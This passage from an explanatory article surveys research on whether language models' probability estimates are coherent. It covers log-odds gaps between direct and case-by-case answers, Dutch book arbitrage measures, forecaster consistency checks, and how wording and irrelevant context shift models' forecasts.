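| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults is present |
| Causal | Counts of outcomes with and without a treatment | A background factor, such as which production line made a battery |
| HoVer | A claim in several parts, with reports on each part | Whether the part linking the others is true, or whether a source is careful |

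The HoVer items come from a public dataset of claims that take several facts to check. Potash used invented names so that models could not answer from memory. Every family except the causal one has one version that gives every rate as a number and another that uses only words such as "usually".

In one source item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Given the evidence, there is a 25.8% chance that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful and a 74.2% chance that it is careless. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. A model has to give each of these five probabilities in a separate conversation, so no answer can influence another. An item with K cases requires 1 + 2K questions.

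Potash measures the gap between the direct answer P(X) and the case-by-case result D in log-odds:

r = logit P(X) − logit D, where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)].

If a model gave the correct four answers for the cases in the plant example but answered 40% when asked directly, r would be −0.41 − (−0.81) = 0.40, or 0.41 if rounded only at the end. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On this scale, the difference between 1% and 2% is about as large as the difference between 33% and 50%.

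### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A gap could arise because the model's answers fluctuate, or because its probabilities really conflict. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The gap for question i in wording k is modelled as

r_ik = μ_i + e_ik,

where μ_i is the lasting gap and e_ik is noise that averages zero. The noise variance σ² is estimated by calculating the variance of the three gaps for each question and averaging over the questions. The persistent incoherence is then

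√(average of r̄_i² − σ²/3),

where r̄_i is the average gap for question i. The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy numbers still contains a third of the noise variance. If the result under the root is negative, the estimate is zero.

Two invented models show the difference. Each has the same three gaps on every question:

| | Gaps in the three wordings | Average size | Noise | Persistent incoherence |
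|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Model B | −0.6, 0, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Averaging over wordings would make model B coherent but would hardly help model A.

Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise includes variation between runs as well as any effect of the wording. The three wordings are also very similar, so a gap that persists across them might still disappear if the question were presented very differently.

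### Results for seven models

Potash compared seven models on the same 95 items. The main results come from the 90 items outside the causal family, and the estimates of noise and persistence come from a subset of them:

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Noise | Persistent incoherence | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
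| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

GPT and Opus were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while more of Gemini's incoherence persisted. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently incoherent on a few. Its persistent figure can exceed its average gap because the persistent figure is calculated by squaring the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight.

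The estimates of persistent incoherence are rough because they rest on only 83 repeated tests from 57 items. Their 95% intervals exclude zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Opus's estimate is zero, but its interval reaches 0.14, so Opus may have as much persistent incoherence as GPT.

All seven models did well on the simpler check that probabilities add up to one. The typical total for an event and its opposite, or for a full set of cases, was within 0.02 of one, even though every answer came from a separate conversation. These totals are better evidence than GPT-5's near-perfect ones, because GPT-5 could often see its earlier answers. Rescaling the probabilities of the cases to add up to exactly one removed little of the gap for most models, so most of the incoherence must come from how the models related the cases to the event.

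The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts. The table shows average gaps in log-odds for the two most coherent models and two of the least coherent:

| Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic, with numbers | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source, with numbers | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| HoVer, with numbers | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
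| Diagnostic, in words | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Source, in words | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| HoVer, in words | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Vague words alone can't explain the failures, because all four models handled verbal fault logs fairly well. The overall averages also depend on the mix of items. Potash compared the models on 20 items from each of the four harder groups but only five from each of the three easiest, including the causal one.

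A HoVer claim is true only if all its parts are true. On these items, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its case-by-case results when the prompt gave numbers, as we would expect from a model that overrates the probability of "A and B". Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its own case-by-case results when the prompt used words. For most models, though, the errors mainly varied from item to item, so a fixed correction would help little.

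The causal items produced only two clear failures, both on the same item. It described 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of its line. Of the 196 batteries that had been charged slowly, 132 (67%) kept their capacity. But 139 of those 196 came from the older line, where 79.1% of slowly charged batteries kept their capacity, compared with 38.6% on the other line. The older line made up only 54% of all 300 batteries, so the correct answer is 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 60.5%. DeepSeek answered 67%, although its separate answers about the two lines were correct and implied 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

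### When the two routes disagree

Because Potash built the items from known probabilities, we can also compare the models' answers with the correct ones. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1. This last comparison is weakest for the best models, since GPT had only two gaps above 0.5 and Opus only four.

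Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If two estimates are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be at least 0.3 from the truth, so a large gap is a reliable sign of error even when the right answer is unknown. A small gap doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate, though. GPT's average error was 0.34, about four times its average gap. Some of that error may be reasonable disagreement about what words mean, because the "true" answer to a verbal item depends on the hidden number that a word like "usually" stands for.

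As in Joy's tests of Jev and Laya, we can't tell from the gap which answer to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the case-by-case result was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all items, it was closer less than half the time for every model. Going through cases helped less here than in Wolf and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that it helps when a model has more information about particular groups than about a whole population. Potash's prompts provide the same evidence either way, so going through cases may only add errors, since the model has to infer more probabilities.

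A model's answers can become more accurate while its probabilities become less well calibrated. On one of Joy's sets of requests to a digital assistant, going through broad categories raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.046 to 0.124.

### Longer reasoning and rarer events

The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, but they also differ from the others in training and developer. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. The correlations between reasoning length and the size of the gap ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every interval included zero. Potash relied on natural variation in reasoning length and did not turn reasoning off or vary the effort setting in the main test, so a model that answers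 without reasoning might still be much less coherent.

Potash kept only items where the event and the cases had true probabilities between 10% and 90%, and where the event's probability differed by at least 10 to 15 points between cases. If the plant were equally likely to close whether or not the Gazette was careful, even a badly wrong estimate of the Gazette's reliability would leave the total unchanged. Excluding such items may make the average gaps larger than they would be on a random mix of questions.

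It also leaves rare events untested. Suppose a model puts the chance of a dam failure at 4% when asked directly, but its answers about the possible causes imply 2%. The two figures differ by only two points, but the first implies twice the expected damage, and the gap in log-odds is 0.71, almost twice Haiku's average. For the items that were tested, the main results treat any probability below 1% as 1%, and any above 99% as 99%. When Potash moved these limits to 0.1% and 99.9%, Gemini's average gap rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while the other models' averages barely changed.

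## Measuring incoherence by the bets it would lose

Probabilities that add up to 114% for three mutually exclusive labels and a gap of 0.4 in log-odds are both signs of incoherence, but they are hard to compare. Both can be put on one scale by measuring how much an agent would lose by betting at the probabilities it states. If the agent will buy and sell bets at those probabilities, anyone who spots an incoherence can choose a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes money whatever happens.

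The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple case. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.51 in both a statement and its negation will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for one worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells both tickets collects $1.02 and pays out exactly $1. If both degrees of belief were 0.49, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets for 98 cents and collect $1.

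Frank Ramsey described bets of this kind in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti turned the idea into a theorem in 1937. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it, two conditions are equivalent for any finite list of events:

- No Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities.
- Some probability measure gives every event on the list its stated probability.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that one half of the theorem follows from averages. Suppose a probability measure fits all the answers. Under that measure, each ticket's average payout equals its price, so any set of bets has an average profit of zero. A set of bets that made money in every outcome would have an average profit above zero, so it can't exist.

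The other half of the result, as Andrews notes, is that if no Dutch book exists, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. Checking only that complements add up to 100% can miss incoherence. Suppose a model gives 30% to each of four non-overlapping ranges in which a share price might end the year, and 70% to the price ending outside each range. Every range and its complement add up to 100%, so the answers pass. But the four ranges add up to 120%, so a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each and profit wherever the price ends.

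### Finding the best set of bets

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i. The bettor buys bᵢ tickets on that event at a price of pᵢ each, and a negative bᵢ means that the bettor sells. A ticket pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. In outcome ω, the bettor's profit is

Π(ω) = b₁·(h₁(ω) − p₁) + … + bₙ·(hₙ(ω) − pₙ),

where hᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Doubling every bet would double the profit, so the formula needs a limit on the total stake. The arbitrage profit is

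L(p) = max over b of [min over ω of Π(ω)], with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the largest number t such that Π(ω) ≥ t in every outcome ω. The calculation requires a list of which events would happen in each outcome, but not the outcome that came true, so researchers can measure a forecast's coherence on the day a model makes it.

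In a test on stock returns, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two together. The parts add up to only 0.7833, so the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the union:

| Where the return falls | Bought at 0.4000 | Bought at 0.3833 | Sold at 0.8167 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
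| First range | +0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | 0.011 |
| Second range | −0.1333 | +0.2056 | −0.0611 | 0.011 |
| Neither | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | +0.2722 | 0.011 |

In every case, the bettor gains about 1.1 cents for each $1 of the tickets' total face value.

### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent:

L(p) = min over coherent q of [max over i of |pᵢ − qᵢ|].

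The arbitrage profit equals the distance from the stated answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities q, where distance means the largest difference on any single event. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof and credits the result to earlier work.

To see why, suppose some coherent q lies within d of the stated answers on every event. If q gave the true probabilities, each ticket's price would be wrong by at most d, so bets with a total stake of one would earn at most d on average. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so the arbitrage profit is at most d.

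The bettor can also reach that limit. If an opponent chooses the odds q and the bettor sees them before betting, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event where q and the stated answers differ most. This earns exactly that difference on average, so the opponent will pick the coherent odds nearest to the stated answers. By the minimax theorem, a bettor who has to choose first, without knowing the odds, can guarantee just as much.

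In the example, the nearest coherent answers are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. Each differs from its stated answer by 0.011. Smaller changes wouldn't be enough, because the three changes together have to close a gap of 0.033.

It follows that the arbitrage profit for an event and its opposite is half the gap between their total probability and one. For a partition into n events, the profit is at least the gap divided by n, so Jev's average total of 114% for three labels implies a profit of at least 0.047 per unit. Rounding coherent probabilities to whole percentages can't create a profit above 0.005, because it changes each answer by at most half a percentage point.

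### Ten checks on forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a betting measure to judge forecasts before anyone knew the results. They took questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and wrote others from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into sets of logically linked questions. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all long superseded, and asked them each linked question separately.

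They checked ten rules, one at a time. The last two columns show how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed:

| Check | What coherent answers satisfy | Site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) stays the same in other words | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
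| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A)·P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | P(A)·P(B given A)·P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)·P(B) + P(A given not B)·P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

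The last rule is the law of total probability with two cases. Some of the lower failure rates are for rules that only set limits, which many inaccurate answers can satisfy. The paraphrase check involves no probability rule that a model could get wrong, yet o1-mini failed it more than half the time. Many of its other failures may therefore come from answers that shift with the wording rather than from a poor grasp of "and", "or" or "given".

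To decide what counts as a failure, Paleka and colleagues treated the answers as prices set by an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)] if it doesn't. (A bet on a conditional question is void if the condition isn't met.) The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the linked questions. If a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the score is

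−2·ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For answers of 50% and 60%, the best new prices are about 45% and 55%, and they guarantee a profit of 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used this profit as the threshold, so a model fails a check if its score is at least 0.01.

The market maker's score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily than the linear program does. Answers of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more than 100%, and answers of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less. The linear program gives both pairs 0.05, but the market maker's score is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. As with Potash's log-odds, this makes sense if rare events matter. Scores from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly.

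Forecasters with better scores also tended to be more accurate. Across forecasters, the average score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations were strongest for the conditional check (0.92 on the site questions and 0.71 on the news questions) and the double conditional check (0.78 and 0.75). The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 on the site questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

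These correlations arise partly because stronger models do better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly more weakly than the average coherence score did. Paleka and colleagues also caution that they tested few forecasters. A forecaster they built to correct its own answers using arbitrage became more coherent on the checks it corrected for, but not reliably more accurate.

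An average over many checks can hide changes in opposite directions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on the ten checks for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after it was trained to forecast. Its average score improved from 0.031 to 0.026, but its score on the negation check worsened from 0.043 to 0.063.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

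In September 2026, researchers used the full linear program to compare 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date. For each pair, the prompt listed the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and defined four ranges for a future return, from a fall of more than one standard deviation to a rise of at least one. Each model gave probabilities to four decimal places for 14 events built from these ranges, such as a single range, its complement, or two ranges together. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session.

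The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On a typical stock-day, at least one of Mistral's answers would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to make them all coherent. A model that answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, because its probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 200%, and each would have to fall by 25 points. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was smaller than rounding to whole percentages can produce.

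The other 13 models scored in between. They included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much more capable than GPT-OSS-120B, so general ability doesn't explain the ranking.

Part of the explanation may be how carefully the models counted. Frequencies taken from a single list always obey the axioms of probability, so a model that answers every question by correctly counting the 60 listed returns will be coherent. The probabilities in the worked example look like such frequencies, since 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. But 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49, so the model seems to have miscounted at least once. If so, its incoherence was a counting error and tells us little about how it handles uncertainty.

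The most coherent models were the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Counting could explain this too, since past frequencies are a sensible forecast of the next return. But the models' Brier scores fell within a narrow range, even though the arbitrage profits made against them differed by a factor of about 100. The test can reveal errors that barely affect a model's accuracy score, because arbitrage profit grows in proportion to the error, while an error of e in a forecast raises the expected Brier score by only e². An error of ten points therefore adds 0.01.

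The measure doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so the researchers could also ask about a single day's return two, five or ten years later. The average profits were 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, respectively. These figures all depend on the prompt, and irrelevant details could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers much less coherent.

### Questions that link assets or days

GPT-OSS-120B also became less coherent when the events were more closely related. In one experiment, each set contained eight events. Four were the possible ranges for one asset, and the other four each combined a range for that asset with a range for a second asset. In the "linked" sets, the combinations paired a single range of the first asset with each of the second asset's four ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that single range. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination used a different range of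 the first asset.

The average profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets. In a similar experiment with two days instead of two assets, it was 0.0021 higher (interval 0.0019 to 0.0023), a large increase for a model whose average profit in the main comparison was 0.002.

Both kinds of set had the same number of events, so the increase can't come from asking more questions. But a linked set has one more equation to satisfy, which gives the bettor another way to win even if the model's errors are no larger. The experiments therefore show that links between events expose more incoherence, but not that the model reasons less well about linked events.

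### Forecasts without a table of data

A list of 60 returns suggests an obvious way to answer, but most questions about politics, technology or culture don't come with such a list, and models have often been less coherent on these. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5. They started from questions such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They checked whether the models' probabilities added up to one, whether the models rated an event at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether they gave the same answer when the same event was described differently.

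When the answers came from separate conversations, a Dutch book existed in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. The rates were far lower when the answers came from a single conversation. But these rates measure only how often a Dutch book exists, not how much it would earn, so a small inconsistency counts as much as a serious one.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that searched the web before answering. For opposite events, the average squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points between the sum of their probabilities and 100%, or an arbitrage profit of about 0.11. For partitions into three or more events, the average squared error was 0.224, a typical gap of about 47 percentage points. Because the errors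 are squared, a few very incoherent forecasts may account for much of both averages.

These gaps are far larger than those in Potash's test, where seven recent models typically gave an event and its opposite probabilities that summed to within two points of 100%, even in separate conversations. Potash's prompts contained all the evidence, but the GPT-5.1 forecaster ran its own searches for each question, so it may have judged an event from one set of articles and its opposite from another. A bettor would profit either way, but the gaps don't show that the model would contradict itself given the same evidence both times.

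### What the profit depends on

Adding events to a test often increases the arbitrage profit and can never reduce it, because the bettor can ignore the new events. If a model's answers contain random errors, the profit from a test with only one event and its opposite reflects a typical error. With seven unrelated pairs, the bettor puts the whole stake on the worst pair, so the profit reflects the largest of seven errors. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if every model answers the same questions. Because only the worst pair counts, a model with one bad pair can also yield the same profit as a model with seven equally bad ones.

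Researchers also can't test everything at once. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes, and the linear program needs a condition for each. Dragonevskiy points out that checking a large collection of logically related claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Paleka and colleagues looked for Dutch books that involve only a few claims at a time. Such tests are much easier to run, but answers that pass them may still conflict in larger combinations.

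Coherent answers can be far from the truth. A forecaster who gives 100% to the same range of returns every day, and 0% to the other three, gets a perfect coherence score. Dragonevskiy found signs of this problem in a model with 7 billion parameters. Its measured incoherence was close to zero, but it was also almost certain about most of its answers, so some of its apparent coherence came from overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% also passes their negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

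The measure also applies to only one moment at a time. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 point that even if an agent violates the usual rule for updating on new evidence, no set of bets based on its new probabilities alone can guarantee a profit against the agent, as long as those probabilities are coherent. A model could therefore have an arbitrage profit of zero both before and after reading a news report and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

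Finally, nobody can collect these profits, because a model that outputs a probability hasn't offered to trade at that price. If asked to trade, it might give different numbers or detect that the bets conflict. The calculation also assumes that the model would buy and sell at the same price, which an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse to do.

Suppose a maxmin agent thinks the chance of drawing red from an urn of red and black balls is between 45% and 55%. It will pay at most 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if red is drawn, and the same for one on black. A researcher who treats both figures as probabilities gets a total of 90%, which implies an arbitrage profit of 0.05. But to collect it, a bettor would have to buy both tickets from the agent for 45 cents each, and the agent won't sell either for less than 55 cents.

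An agent that sets separate buying and selling prices for each bet avoids a guaranteed loss as long as some coherent set of probabilities lies between those prices. Dragonevskiy attributes this result to the statistician Peter Walley, who published it in 1991. To tell ambiguity aversion from incoherence, researchers would have to ask a model for both prices. If no coherent set of probabilities lies between them, ambiguity aversion can't explain the conflict among the prices.

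## How wording, context and grouping change the answers

A probability measure assigns each event one number, however it is described, so two questions about the same event must get the same answer. Filbry and colleagues call this requirement extensionality. In one test, they asked models how likely it was that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. In a separate conversation, they asked how likely it was that the death toll would reach four figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 3% to the first question and 10% to the second, while Gemma 4 answered 20% and 10%.

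Some pairs of questions only look equivalent. One pair asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so striking down should be no more likely than blocking. Qwen2.5's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" may therefore be coherent. Gemini's answers of 30% and 35% look wrong whether or not the two questions are treated as equivalent.

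The context of a question can also carry information. A forecast about a company's shares may reasonably change when the prompt includes a news headline about the company, but not when it mentions that the user had coffee. Many remarks fall between these cases. A user who feels optimistic about a stock, for example, may have a good reason. Whatever information the context adds, a model's answers within that context must still fit a single probability measure to be coherent.

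### Noise, framing and stable incoherence

Suppose a researcher asks three models for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, using two wordings and running each twice. The table shows the sum of the two probabilities each time:

| Model | Wording 1, run 1 | Wording 1, run 2 | Wording 2, run 1 | Wording 2, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 110% | 90% | 94% | 106% |
| Sensitive to framing | 110% | 110% | 90% | 90% |
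| Stable but incoherent | 110% | 110% | 110% | 110% |

Averaging repeated runs fixes the noisy model but not the other two. Averaging over wordings fixes the second model, but only because its errors happen to cancel. Fixing the third requires adjusting the two answers together or getting the model to consider both events at once.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) separates noise from framing, which Potash's test of rewording did not. It asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same odds in terms of gains or losses, and ran each prompt three times. Answers to the two descriptions disagreed much more often than repeated answers to the same description. The models favoured more risk when the prompt described losses. This shift averaged 0.535 when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, and 0.109 when it was 80%. The effect persisted when conversational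 paraphrases replaced the original templates.

GPT-3.5, now obsolete, showed an early sign of the same pattern. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which the model repeatedly divided 100 points between two goods at different prices. Its choices stayed about as consistent when the researchers raised the temperature, but became much less consistent when the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". The change in wording also made people's choices less consistent, but the effect was much smaller.

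Ordinary paraphrasing seems to matter less, at least for the choices of recent models. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose between two options in clinical cases. Rewording the cases reversed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The rate rose sharply only when they reversed the ethical meaning of a case.

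Stable choices don't show that the underlying probabilities are stable, though, since Gemini's 3% and 10% for the same event might well lead to the same decision. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) looked at the probabilities that models assign to candidate words. Paraphrases mostly made little difference there too, and irrelevant distractions had a modest effect, but the order of the evidence mattered. Order shouldn't matter unless it is itself informative, because the same facts support the same conclusion in any order.

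### Irrelevant remarks and extra information

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran the comparison of 15 models on a hundred stock-days. They then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15, whose average arbitrage profit with the original prompt was 0.002. The table shows how the profit changed when every question about a stock came with the same addition:

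| Addition to the prompt | Change in arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Significant decrease |
| Instructions to count the returns in each range, start from those proportions and then apply judgment | Large increase |
| The company's name | Smaller but significant increase |
| The company's name and a recent headline about it | Large increase |
| The user's gut feeling that the probability is around 70% | One of the two largest increases from a personal remark |
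| The user's optimism | The other of the two largest |
| The user's coffee that morning, a phone battery at 70%, fear about the stock, or savings invested in the company | Significant increases |
| The user's love of gambling | Not among the significant increases |

Irrelevant details raised the profit by as much as an order of magnitude, which would take it from 0.002 to about 0.02. A small change in the answers can produce a profit of this size. Suppose a model starts with coherent answers, and the mention of 70% pulls each of them 5% of the way towards 70%. A range with a probability of 20% now gets 22.5%. The four ranges add up to 109%, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.0225.

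The arbitrage profit also does not detect some effects of irrelevant remarks. If the user's optimism made the model raise its probabilities for gains and lower those for losses by matching amounts, the answers could change a lot and still be coherent. A full test would also compare each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the remark.

Telling the model to count made it less coherent, possibly because the last step of the instructions asked it to apply its own judgment. Frequencies counted from one list are automatically coherent, but a model that adjusts them in 14 separate sessions has no way to make the adjustments match. A company name or a headline also gives the model a reason to depart from the frequencies, while a ready-made count makes them easier to use. This can't be the whole explanation, because coffee and a phone battery give the model no such reason.

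Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Averaging up to five answers before looking for a Dutch book reduced the profit only modestly, so repeating the questions does little to correct the incoherence. This model is closest to the stable but incoherent one in the invented example. Other models may be noisier, and Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether those models react to the same remarks.

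### Stated odds and past results

A prompt can give the odds of a gamble as a number or show a list of past results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared these two formats in 20 models, using three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 against a certain 3,500. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 simulated payoffs from each option. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, turned gains into losses, and asked for no explanation, one sentence or a brief mathematical reason. Each model answered 324 questions ten times, and 360 Americans chose between the same gambles.

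The models fell into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always chooses the option with the higher average payoff. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. People's choices correlated at 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from this rule. All of these models are now well behind the frontier.

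An agent can have coherent probabilities without maximising its average payoff. A cautious one might take the certain 3,500 even though the gamble is worth 4,000 on average. Swapping the order of the options is a cleaner test, because it changes neither the odds nor the prizes. Reasoning models made nearly the same choices in either order, while order strongly influenced conversational models. People behaved more like the reasoning models.

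Reasoning models were again much more consistent than conversational ones across gains and losses, but this result is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues replaced a chance of winning 5,000 with a chance of losing 5,000, and counted a model as consistent if it reversed its choice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* instead described the same outcome in two ways. In Ge and colleagues' test, an agent that disliked risk might choose the certain gain in one case and the certain loss in the other, and so be counted as inconsistent even if its probabilities were coherent.

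Every model's choices moved away from payoff maximisation when it saw past results instead of stated odds. The change was moderate for the leading reasoning models and much larger for their conversational counterparts. Some change is reasonable, because a short list of results is weaker evidence than the true odds. In one pair of options, a 33% chance of 100 is worth 33 on average, and a 34% chance of 96 is worth 32.64. With 20 results from each, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard error of about 15, so the worse option will often look better. But all the models faced this problem, so it can't explain why the conversational models changed so much more.

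A list of past results leaves the true odds partly unknown, so this is a choice under ambiguity. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the models dislike ambiguity, because each question showed both options in the same format. To find out, researchers could measure matching probabilities for gambles described only by past results.

Ge and colleagues attribute the split between the two groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Among open models from the same family, the version with this training consistently behaved more like a payoff maximiser when the prompt stated the odds. The advantage was less reliable when the prompt gave past results instead, and even most of the open reasoning models then changed their choices a lot. Asking for a reason didn't reliably make up for missing this training. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to payoff maximisation,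 but asking for a mathematical reason often moved conversational models away again.

### Changing an answer by the right amount

Relevant new information should change a model's answer by an amount that probability theory can determine. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so that models could not rely on memory. The prompt gave the probability of each protein before any experiments, the typical range of its properties, and the results of experiments on an unidentified sample. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of each protein by multiplying its starting probability by the probability of the results if the sample is that protein, then rescaling the products to add up to one.

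In one example with four equally likely proteins, a single measurement almost ruled out two of them. The correct probabilities for the other two were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning and exactly the right figures when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it identified the more likely protein but greatly underestimated the strength of the evidence, an error that Dutch books can't reveal.

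A harder version had no exact formula, so a model needed to run a simulation. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need but could not run code. It described a simulation anyway and gave 84.7% to a protein whose correct probability was 26.1%. With access to a Python program, it gave 26.6%. Gemma 4, also unable to run code, identified this limit and made a numerical approximation instead.

### Separate sessions and shared conversations

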